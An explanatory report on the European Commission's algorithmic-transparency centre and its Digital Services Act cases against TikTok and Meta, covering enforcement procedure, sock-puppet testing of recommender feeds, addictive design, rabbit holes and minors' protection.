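# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and the Digital Services Act cases against TikTok, Meta, AliExpress and Temu

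## What is ECAT, and where does it enter a Digital Services Act case?

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a scientific unit of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. Its researchers study the software that social networks, online shops and search engines use to choose what each person sees. They also help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission has brought cases against TikTok, Meta (over Facebook and Instagram), and the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu. All of these cases concern, at least in part, the design of feeds, recommendations or rewards, which ECAT studies. The Commission rarely names ECAT when it announces a case, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the unit did.

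The Commission launched ECAT in April 2023 as part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2026) says on its website that it works closely with DG CONNECT, the separate Commission department that runs DSA cases against the largest platforms.

The JRC inaugurated the centre in Seville, according to CDE Almería's *European Commission launches European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*. Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters* reports that ten researchers from an existing JRC observatory on AI were to start the work, and that the JRC was looking for about twenty more people, including data experts, algorithm designers and algorithm auditors. The same article places most of the team in Seville and the rest in Ispra, Italy, and in Brussels. The planned team was therefore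 about thirty people, though ECAT's own description of itself gives no headcount.

### The duties in dispute

The cases rest on a few articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The heaviest duties apply only to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population) and which the Commission has formally designated.

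Under Article 34, such a platform must identify and assess the systemic risks that its service creates. The Act sorts these into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content, which includes illegal products;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

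The company must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must consider how its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the videos, posts or products each user sees, affects the risks. Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found, for instance by changing the interface or testing and adapting the recommender system.

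Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It is not limited to the largest platforms.

Two further articles deal directly with recommender systems. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in its recommendations, and why. If it offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users switch between them easily within the feed itself. Article 38 requires a very large platform to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's tastes.

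Some of these duties are far easier to check than others. Anyone with an account can see whether an app has a feed that does not use profiling and how many taps it takes to reach, but compliance with Articles 34 and 35 is harder to judge. The Commission need not prove that a feed made a particular teenager ill, because the duty covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. It must, however, show that the company's risk assessment was not diligent or that its countermeasures were not "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A company with a long risk report and a screen-time tool will argue that it has complied, and settling that dispute requires knowledge of how the system actually behaves.

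### From the first letter to the action plan

The case against X, formerly Twitter, is useful for following the stages because the full decision is public. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026, and the Commission published the 181-page document months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. The breaches concerned X's "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision did not cover X's feed, but the procedure is the same.

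A case usually begins with a request for information, a letter with questions and a deadline. The Commission can send one before it opens formal proceedings. X received its first on 12 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), and had to account for its compliance with ten articles of the Act. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.

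The next step is formal proceedings, which the Commission opened against X on 18 December 2023. Opening proceedings means only that the Commission suspects a breach, but it stops national regulators from pursuing the matter themselves.

If the suspicion grows stronger, the Commission issues preliminary findings, as it did for X on 12 July 2024. These are a reasoned accusation, which the Commission may still drop. The company can see the file and has at least 14 days to reply in writing. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, also gives its view, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of it.

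A case can then end with a ruling on whether the company broke the Act, or with commitments, which are promises that the company offers and the Commission makes binding under Article 71. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes this second outcome as in effect a settlement. TikTok took this route when it promised to withdraw its TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU permanently. A company can offer commitments at any point in the proceedings, so a case may end without the Commission issuing preliminary findings. Breaking a commitment carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act.

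A Digital Services Act case can end in a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. X was fined €120 million on 5 December 2025 in the first such decision under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). *DSA tracker #9* (datalawgy) reports that Temu has since been fined €200 million.

Besides paying any fine, a company that breaches the duties specific to very large platforms (including Articles 34, 35 and 38) must draw up an action plan, which must include an independent audit of whether the company carries it out. The Board has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the measures are sufficient. The Commission accepted X's plan on 16 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*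 (2026). That was two years and nine months after the first letter. A recommender system can change a great deal in that time, so investigators who test a feed early in a case may have to test it again before the case ends.

### Powers that call for technical staff

The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission stronger tools than written questions. Under Article 40, it can demand the data it needs to check compliance and make a platform explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Under Article 69, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff about how the systems work. Under Article 72, it can order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and to keep documents the company might otherwise delete.

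Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), the European Commission may choose the technical interface through which a company gives access to its systems. It can also ask for data in real time or in bulk, and run its own searches on the company's databases.

None of this is much use without people who know which data to ask for, can write the query and notice when an engineer's answer is evasive. This is the obvious place for ECAT to enter a case, but its involvement in any given case is still an inference, because Article 64 requires the Commission to develop expertise without naming a unit to do it.

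### What the methods can show

ECAT lists four kinds of work that bear on enforcement and yield quite different evidence: inspecting algorithmic systems, running technical tests on them, advising on how regulators and researchers can get secure access to data, and measuring systemic risks and efforts to reduce them.

An inspection looks at a system from the inside, through documentation, code, logs, the company's own experiments and its engineers' explanations. It can reveal what the company built the recommender system to maximise, which signals count most, and what staff learned when they tried a change. But a recommender system learns from its users, so reading the code will not show an investigator what a 14-year-old sees at midnight. An inspector also depends on what the company chose to measure. If the company never counted how many minors scroll at night, an inspector will find no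 figure, although that gap might itself count against the company under Article 34.

Technical tests examine a platform from the outside. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes examples from the X decision. The Commission tested X's advertising archive and found that every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and twenty seconds to arrive, because the search tool always ran 100 checks of two seconds each. A French research institute had searched the archive for advertisements shown to a sample of French users and found only 58% of them, and the Commission's own research supported this finding. Such tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them. They resemble the work ECAT says it does, but Fabbri credits them to the Commission without naming a unit, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that ECAT ran them.

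A feed is harder to test than an archive. Researchers usually do it with test accounts, often called "sock puppets". A person or a program operates each account according to a fixed script and records what the platform recommends. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 of these accounts during the 2024 US election and collected 217,064 different videos, more than a thousand per account. This was academic work unconnected to ECAT, but it gives an idea of the scale such an audit needs.

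The method works like an experiment. When accounts differ only in whom they follow, a consistent difference in their feeds probably comes from how the recommender system responds to that choice. In *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), which also used about 200 test accounts, some accounts followed ten lifestyle influencers and two news channels, others six of each, and others two influencers and ten news channels. Every group got campaign posts, seemingly because the posts were popular, but the groups that followed more news got more of them. The researchers call this evidence rudimentary. TikTok suits the method especially well. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), who ran 323 such experiments for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, point out that its main feed consists almost entirely of algorithmic recommendations, so users'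 own choices affect the result less than on other platforms.

Test accounts can show whether a recommender system creates a rabbit hole, where a user who engages with one kind of content is shown more and more of it, and how quickly that happens. They cannot show how many real teenagers this happens to. They also cannot show how it affects those teenagers, because a script does not get hooked, tired or lonely, or lose sleep. The platform may also detect the accounts and treat them differently, and a feed recorded in a web browser may not match the one in the phone app.

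The results also depend heavily on how the fake accounts are scripted to behave. In its August 2024 newsletter, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2024) interviewed Debbie Ging, a professor at Dublin City University, about a study that used fake accounts of young men on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. All the accounts received misogynist or otherwise toxic material within 26 minutes, including those that had looked only for ordinary "male-interest" content. Such material made up 34.7% of what the accounts received on TikTok and 61.5% on YouTube Shorts. A company's lawyer will reply that no real boy scrolls like that. The only good way to answer is with the platform's own usage data, which outsiders rarely get but the Commission can demand, so a case about a feed needs both fake-account tests and platform data.

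Advice on data access affects whether anyone gets usable data, though it produces no evidence by itself. Measuring systemic risks includes using research about harm to work out which design features contribute to it and how much. Good work of this kind can show that a risk was foreseeable, which is half of what an Article 34 case must show, but not that a particular company neglected the risk.

The yearly independent audits that platforms must pay for under Article 37 leave much of this testing undone. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined a selection of the audit reports and found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth. They want auditors to simulate users and watch how the algorithms respond. As long as auditors mostly do not do this, the Commission has good reason to run its own tests.

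### What ECAT has said about its part in cases

ECAT gave one of its most direct descriptions of its role in enforcement in its August 2024 newsletter. It wrote that over the summer it had supported enforcement "by contributing to case investigations" and had also helped to prepare secondary legislation, but it named no case. In the same issue, it reported the preliminary findings against X and the end of TikTok Lite's rewards, but did not claim to have contributed to either.

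Astrid Bertrand, a researcher who had joined at the start of 2024, said she was gathering scientific evidence on social media addiction, focusing on specific design elements and changes that might reduce the risk. She also worked on self-harm and recommender systems. The Commission later accused TikTok of this sort of addictive design. Some of her work probably reached the case team, but she did not connect it with any case.

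The newsletter also advertises a call for tenders from outside contractors to help DSA case teams with market intelligence, evidence gathering and compliance monitoring. So when the Commission mentions a test in a press release, the testers may have been ECAT's scientists, DG CONNECT's own staff, a contractor or a university.

Later publications are no more specific. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), summarising the November 2024 newsletter, write that ECAT contributes expertise to the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role", and the summary of the June 2025 issue uses the same wording. In a job notice, ECAT seeks computer scientists, ideally with a focus on algorithmic design and auditing, which is consistent with case work but does not prove that ECAT does any. The call for the *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2026) covers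 generative AI and systemic risks, including online addiction.

The silence is partly Commission policy. Virkkunen, answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, told the European Parliament that the Commission cannot comment on the findings of ongoing investigations. That is a fair reason to keep quiet while a case is open, but a poor one for not saying afterwards who did the testing.

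### Is ECAT independent enough?

ECAT belongs to the European Commission, which opens a case, investigates it, decides it and sets the fine. The JRC is a separate department from DG CONNECT, but both are part of the Commission. The worry is that scientists whose colleagues already suspect a feed of being addictive have a reason to design a test that will confirm it, and to leave a null result unreported. The Commission must check that outside experts are independent of the company, looking back over 24 months of contracts, but the rules contain no equivalent test of independence from the Commission.

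X made a complaint of this kind, alleging that the investigation was partial, that the Commission had mishandled exculpatory information and that the file was incomplete. The Commission rejected all of these claims, which is unsurprising because it was judging complaints about itself.

A company can still defend itself. Once the Commission issues preliminary findings, the company can see every document they mention, apart from confidential passages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the accessible file without redactions, under a duty of secrecy. The Commission may base its decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. The company can then go to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or raise a fine. The courts do not always side with the Commission. Peers records that TikTok and Meta both won at first instance over their supervisory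 fees, though the Commission has appealed, while Amazon and Zalando lost their challenges to being designated. X has challenged its fine in court.

An exception for the Commission's internal documents weakens the company's right to see the file. If the Commission cites an ECAT test in its preliminary findings, the company can see that test, but an ECAT memo advising that another test was inconclusive might well count as internal and be withheld. Neither the Act's article on file access nor the procedural rule on it mentions ECAT, so this is an interpretation, and a court might disagree.

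Moving the work elsewhere is being discussed. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a call for a new body, although the headline cites a gap in enforcement, not bias.

An easier remedy is to publish the tests. Fabbri observes that outside researchers could in principle reproduce most of the evidence against X, so he finds the Commission's secrecy hard to justify. He is right about the advertising archive, where it hardly matters who timed the search tool as long as anyone can repeat the test. Publication would help less in a case about a feed if the decisive evidence is usage data that only the company and the Commission have seen.

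## What did the Commission find in TikTok's rewards, feed and design?

Two of the Commission's DSA cases against TikTok deal with how the company designs its service. One concerned a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app and ended in August 2024 with binding commitments and no finding of a breach. The main case, opened on 19 February 2024, covers the ordinary app and its feed. By early December 2026 the Commission had issued five sets of preliminary findings in it but no non-compliance decision.

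### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for using it, in France and Spain. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish text of its official summary of the case, lists five tasks that earned points: watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. Users could swap the points for gift cards from companies such as Amazon and PayPal, or for virtual coins to spend on gifts for TikTok creators. According to Lacourt's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (2024), TikTok aimed the programme at adults, but the Commission suspected that the company had no effective way of checking ages.

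The DSA allows platforms to reward their users, but Article 34 requires a prior risk assessment for any feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The legal problem was that TikTok launched the programme without one. TikTok replied that it had done a preliminary analysis, concluded that the programme should not have such an impact, and was therefore not required to do a full assessment.

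The rule is awkward because a company has to judge the risk before it knows whether it must assess it. But TikTok's reading is still hard to accept. A scheme that gives out gift cards for daily log-ins exists to make people use the app more often, which is why the Commission thought it likely to encourage behavioural addiction.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over a risk assessment. It extended the deadline, but TikTok still sent nothing. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. On 22 July the company offered commitments without admitting a breach, and on 5 August the Commission made them binding, 105 days after opening the case. This was the first case it closed under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite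 Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another one that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission concluded that extra safeguards could not have solved the problem, because the rewards themselves created the risk. It never had to show that anyone had become addicted, and there was probably little data on this because the programme had run so briefly. The commitments also did not settle the legal question of when a new feature is risky enough to need an assessment before launch.

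### Addictive design

TikTok could give up a points scheme without changing its main app, but the Commission's preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 concern the main app. The Commission objected to four features: infinite scroll, which loads new videos for as long as the user keeps swiping; autoplay, which starts each video without a tap; push notifications, which prompt people to come back; and the highly personalised recommender system. The feed has no last video, so the user has to decide to stop without a natural break like the end of a television programme.

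The Commission argues that TikTok constantly "rewards" people with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It says this weakens self-control and may lead to compulsive behaviour.

Irregular rewards also make people more likely to repeat an action in the hope of another reward, and people may gradually lose the ability to stop, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains. A user may keep scrolling after a dull video because the next one might be good. Deirdre Robertson, a researcher at the Irish institute ESRI, said some people compare such features to slot machines, according to RTÉ's *European Commission accuses TikTok of creating 'addictive design'*.

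The phrase "addictive design" does not appear in the DSA (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, *Addictive design on online platforms*), so the Commission has to rely on the duties to assess and reduce risks to minors and to well-being. It says TikTok's assessments disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could presumably work out both from its own records, which makes the omission hard to excuse. Officials told reporters they had found serious shortcomings in several of the company's yearly reports.

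The other charge is that TikTok's safeguards do not work. The company has plenty of them, and RTÉ gives its account in some detail:

- Accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds start with a screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day.
- A guided meditation interrupts the feed of any teenager still on the app after 10 pm, and a stronger prompt follows for those who carry on.
- Push notifications stop at 9 pm for users aged 13 to 15 and at 10 pm for those aged 16 and 17.
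- Parents can set further limits through a feature called Family Pairing.
- Users can earn badges for staying off the app at night.

The Commission answers that the time-management tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction, and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. Knowing what share of teenagers stop when they reach the 60-minute limit would do much to settle this, but neither the Commission's announcement nor TikTok's public reply includes that figure.

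The Commission lists as evidence TikTok's risk assessment reports, its internal data and documents, its answers to several requests for information, a review of scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. Officials also cited a French parliamentary report in which 8% of 12- to 15-year-olds spent more than five hours on TikTok, a Danish study in which users as young as eight averaged more than two hours a day, and a Polish study in which 13- to 18-year-olds used TikTok more than any other platform after midnight.

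These figures measure how much young people use TikTok. They do not show that infinite scroll or autoplay is the cause, since a teenager can spend five hours on an app for other reasons. If the Commission can separate the effects of individual features, it probably does so with TikTok's internal data, which the public has not seen.

TikTok argues that scientists disagree about the effects of screen time, and quotes a 2025 UNICEF study that found "no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health". This would be a strong reply to a claim that hours on TikTok make children ill, but it is a weaker reply to the charge that TikTok failed to look at signs of compulsive use, because scientific uncertainty is a reason to look harder. The study does help TikTok on remedies, because a redesign of the whole app is harder to justify when the harm is less certain.

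The Commission says TikTok needs to change "the basic design of its service", for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", implementing effective screen-time breaks (including at night) and changing the recommender system. "Over time" could mean that TikTok should phase the feature out, or that the scroll should stop once a user has been on the app for a while. The second would be a far smaller change. Negreiro and Anaç think optional controls and small adjustments might not be enough.

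### The rabbit hole effect

On 6 November 2026 the Commission addressed how TikTok's main feed, "For You", picks the next video. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. The system counts watching as well as liking, so it treats someone who cannot look away from a distressing video as if they had enjoyed it.

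An invented example shows how the loop works. Suppose a feed shows 100 videos per session, 10 of them about dieting, and the recommender system divides each session among topics in proportion to viewing time in the previous one. One user watches each dieting video for 20 seconds and every other video for 10. After the first session, the user has spent 200 seconds on dieting and 900 on everything else, so dieting gets 200/1,100 of the next session, or about 18 videos. In the four sessions after that it gets 31, 47, 64 and 78. The number rises because the user keeps watching dieting videos for longer than the others, even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

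If tapping "not interested" halves the 78 dieting videos to 39, but the user still lingers on the ones that remain, the number climbs back to 56 in the next session and 72 in the one after. A rule against showing more than two dieting videos in a row would break up the stream but still allow 67 in every 100. Real systems weigh many more signals and users get bored, so an actual feed may narrow more slowly or not at all.

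TikTok uses measures of both kinds. Its "dispersion" measure is meant to stop the feed from showing a run of similar videos, and users can refresh the feed or tap "not interested". Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials said dispersion is ineffective, refreshing helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission says this is because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

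Independent research partly supports this. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that "not interested" was the most effective explicit signal a user could send, though TikTok had made it hard to find in the interface. Once their accounts stopped sending such signals, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment discusses "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok rated the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so a reader cannot tell how it rated rabbit holes in particular.

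To support the lower rating, TikTok drew on its removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola's best point is that the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user tools by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

According to a Bloomberg report recounted by Martin, an internal TikTok review found that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing their feeds with those of other users would show how well the changes worked. Nothing public indicates whether the Commission has such a comparison.

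The Commission ran its own tests, which it had not listed among its evidence in February. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data and had studied some 20,000 videos, with help from mental-health specialists and people who know how such systems are designed. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, citing trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". This choice helps the Commission because TikTok cannot answer that better moderation would have removed the videos. It also makes the case harder to prove, because all of the harm has to come from repetition.

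The value of the 20,000 videos as evidence depends on how investigators collected them. Officials have not said whose feeds the videos came from, and they keep the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game the tests. The academic study of the 2024 US election described earlier collected more than ten times as many videos. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable if the aim is to show that a feed repeats itself, but the Commission will have to rely on the internal documents to show why it does. TikTok's outside lawyers and experts should be able to examine the tests the Commission relies on, but the engineers who know the feed best may not.

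Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system, and that they knew of no one else in the world who had done so. One said the investigation was "addressing a business model". The officials somewhat overstated the novelty, because the February findings had already named the recommender system among the addictive features. The Commission's objection to a particular signal the system learns from is new.

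The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend content, and make user controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also wants regular tests of the algorithm.

Dropping viewing time would hurt TikTok most. TikTok gets a viewing time for every video a person sees, but most people like only some of what they watch, so it would lose much of what it knows about its users. They would probably spend less time on the feed, and TikTok would have fewer chances to show advertisements. The change also wouldn't completely end the feedback loop, because a feed based on explicit preferences would still show more dieting videos to a teenager who taps "like" on them.

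In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision.

### Minors' accounts and advertisements

The findings of 24 July 2026 also concern the feed, but they focus on minors who appear in the videos. Minors can make their accounts public, which lets anyone see their videos, even without a TikTok account. TikTok may also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes that by default only people the minor has accepted should see the content, and that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos in the For You feed. The Commission was also dissatisfied with private accounts because strangers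 could easily find them through other users' follower lists, according to *EU warns TikTok over child safety lapses, threatens fines* (2026). TikTok said it was committed to protecting minors.

Two other strands have little to do with design. In May 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's public ad archive, and it closed that strand in December 2025 by making TikTok's commitments binding. In October 2025 it also issued findings on researchers' access to data.

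### TikTok's rejection and the slow pace

TikTok disputes the findings about its design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February a spokesperson called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to fight them by every available means. In November the company said that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, but it has not said publicly which statements it considers wrong. TikTok may be more willing to compromise than its statements suggest, since the Commission said in February that the company had cooperated throughout and had offered ideas.

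Critics have mostly complained that the Commission is too slow. In February Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) called for urgent action. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the November findings but calls slow enforcement the DSA's great weakness. She writes that in Amnesty's tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Amnesty published its first research on this in 2023, three years before the Commission reached a similar view.

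Dittmer blames the way the law works, because platforms write their own risk reports and the regulator must then prove, without clear standards, that the reports or the safeguards fall short. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. The TikTok case partly supports her view, because much of the argument is about whether a meditation prompt or a dispersion model counts as "effective", and the DSA sets no numerical threshold for that.

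The European Commission has issued five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok but has not fined it. The findings led to binding commitments on advertising, but the Commission has not ordered TikTok to change its feed or its scroll. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily" in breach. In the case against X, nearly 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. At that pace, a decision on addictive design would come in the summer of 2027 and one on rabbit holes in the spring of 2028. Other platforms have reason to watch the result, because the Commission made similar findings about addictive design on Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

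### ECAT's part

The Commission's web announcements of these findings do not name ECAT, but ECAT has documented work it did on the same subjects while the main case was under way. In ECAT's August 2024 newsletter, Astrid Bertrand described her research on social media addiction, platform design, recommender systems and self-harm. That autumn ECAT also hosted two roundtables with experts on topics ranging from sleep and eye health to body image and self-harm, according to its *Minors health and social media* (2025).

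ECAT's review overlaps closely with the Commission's findings, in which sleep and night-time use matter in February and body image in November. The case team probably didn't ignore the review, since ECAT's job is to support the team, but the shared subjects don't show which findings, if any, drew on ECAT's work. It is also unclear whether ECAT contributed to the tests. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, but Martin's report does not identify who built them.

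## What did the Commission find about minors and addictive design on Facebook and Instagram?

The Commission accuses Meta of much the same addictive design as TikTok. Its case against Meta also covers children too young to have an account. The Commission has made no findings yet about rabbit holes on Facebook or Instagram. According to the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, Meta reports 259 million monthly users in the EU for each service, nearly twice as many as TikTok. By early December 2026 the Commission had issued four sets of preliminary findings against Meta but no non-compliance decision.

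### Two sets of proceedings

The Commission opened two sets of proceedings against Meta in spring 2024, sixteen days apart. The proceedings opened on 30 April cover deceptive advertising, political content, the tools for reporting illegal content and researchers' access to data, according to *European Commission initiates formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act*. They also cover the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time, according to SCL's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram* (2024).

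When it opened proceedings on 16 May, the Commission suspected that Facebook and Instagram, including their algorithms, might stimulate behavioural addiction in children and create rabbit holes, and it doubted Meta's age checks (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act* (2024)).

| Opened | Question | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
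| 30 April 2024 | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 |
| 30 April 2024 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, 24 October 2025 |
| 30 April 2024 | Deceptive advertising | Preliminary findings on scam advertisements, 3 December 2026 |
| 30 April 2024 | Disinformation, visibility of political content, election monitoring | Under investigation |
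| 16 May 2024 | Children under 13 | Preliminary findings, 29 April 2026 |
| 16 May 2024 | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 |
| 16 May 2024 | Rabbit holes | Under investigation |

Only the issue in the first row has been resolved. In October 2025 the Commission objected to needless steps and manipulative design in Meta's tools for reporting illegal content, and to an appeals system that did not let users explain themselves. Meta denied any breach but later offered commitments, which it has four months to carry out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said other investigations had not ended the same way because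 platforms had not offered strong enough commitments.

### Children under 13

Meta's terms set the minimum age at 13. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 29 April, describes three failures to enforce that limit. A child can open an account with a false birth date because Meta has no effective way of checking it. Reaching the form to report an underage user takes up to seven clicks, and the form does not fill in the user's details automatically. Meta also often fails to follow up properly on reports, so the child can keep using the service.

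Meta's November promise of two-click reporting probably does not help with underage accounts. It applies to reports of illegal content, which Meta agreed to separate from reports about breaches of its terms. An 11-year-old's Instagram account is a breach of the terms.

The Commission also calls Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and says it contradicts evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Instagram, Facebook or both. The announcement does not identify the studies behind this estimate or give Meta's figure, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

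The number of underage users depends on which ages the percentage covers. If it covers all children from birth to 12, and hardly any child under nine has an account, then about 33% to 39% of 9- to 12-year-olds use the services. If the studies covered only 9- to 12-year-olds, the number of underage users is less than a third as large. Either result would be embarrassing for Meta, which says it does not allow underage users.

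The Commission measured Meta against guidelines on protecting minors that it issued in 2025. Article 28 requires a "high level" of protection for minors but does not define that level, and the guidelines partly clarify it. In them, the Commission endorses age estimation, which infers a person's age from signs such as a face, and age verification, which checks it against something like an identity document. Any method must be accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory.

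These demands conflict, since the age checks that are hardest to fool tend to require the most from all users, including adults. The Commission has designed a blueprint for an age verification app that is meant to protect users' privacy. Because the central charge is that Meta fails to enforce its own rule, the company would gain little by objecting that the benchmark is newer than the case.

When the proceedings opened in 2024, Meta said it had spent a decade developing more than 50 tools and policies to protect young people, and that the whole industry faced the same challenge (Value The Markets' *Facebook and Instagram face fresh scrutiny*). The number of tools is little evidence that any of them detects a false birth date. Some may depend on a true one, because a child who claims to be 18 would presumably not get the settings that Meta switches on for teenagers.

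### Addictive design

Those teenage settings are part of the dispute over addictive design. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026), the European Commission says that Meta did not consider highly personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll when it assessed its risks. It also says that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the services at night and how its optimisation of formats such as reels (short videos) and stories (posts that normally vanish after a day) could lead to compulsive use.

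If Meta's risk reports leave out infinite scroll, the Commission can prove that part of its case by pointing to the reports. That part would be harder to prove if Meta discussed the feature briefly and the two sides disagree about whether that was enough.

As with TikTok, the Commission says that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools and that its parental controls require too much of parents. It adds that the time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, do not meaningfully reduce use, and it doubts that tips and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page do enough.

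The most important of these claims is that the tools do not meaningfully reduce use, because it concerns their effect. A prompt that users can dismiss might still work if many of them choose to stop. The Commission has not published figures on this effect for Meta's tools or for TikTok's 60-minute limit. For Meta, it presumably relies on the company's internal data, which it lists among its evidence.

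Meta disagreed with the findings and said they did not accurately reflect the "significant steps we've taken to protect teens", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding*. One of those steps is Teen Accounts, a set of restrictions that Instagram applies to teenage users. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, tried them with test accounts and reports in *Meta preliminarily found in breach of the DSA over addictive design* that the accounts still had autoplay, infinite scroll, persistent notifications and repeated prompts to look at recommended content. The accounts also received screen-time reminders.

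The test shows that Meta added safeguards around the features without removing them, but not whether the reminders work on real teenagers.

Most of the reasoning matches the TikTok findings of February 2026. The Commission objects to the same four features, uses the same phrase about the brain's "autopilot mode" and again criticises the neglect of data on night-time use. It also lists the same kinds of evidence, including risk reports, internal data and interviews with experts on addiction. The criticism of reels and stories is specific to Meta.

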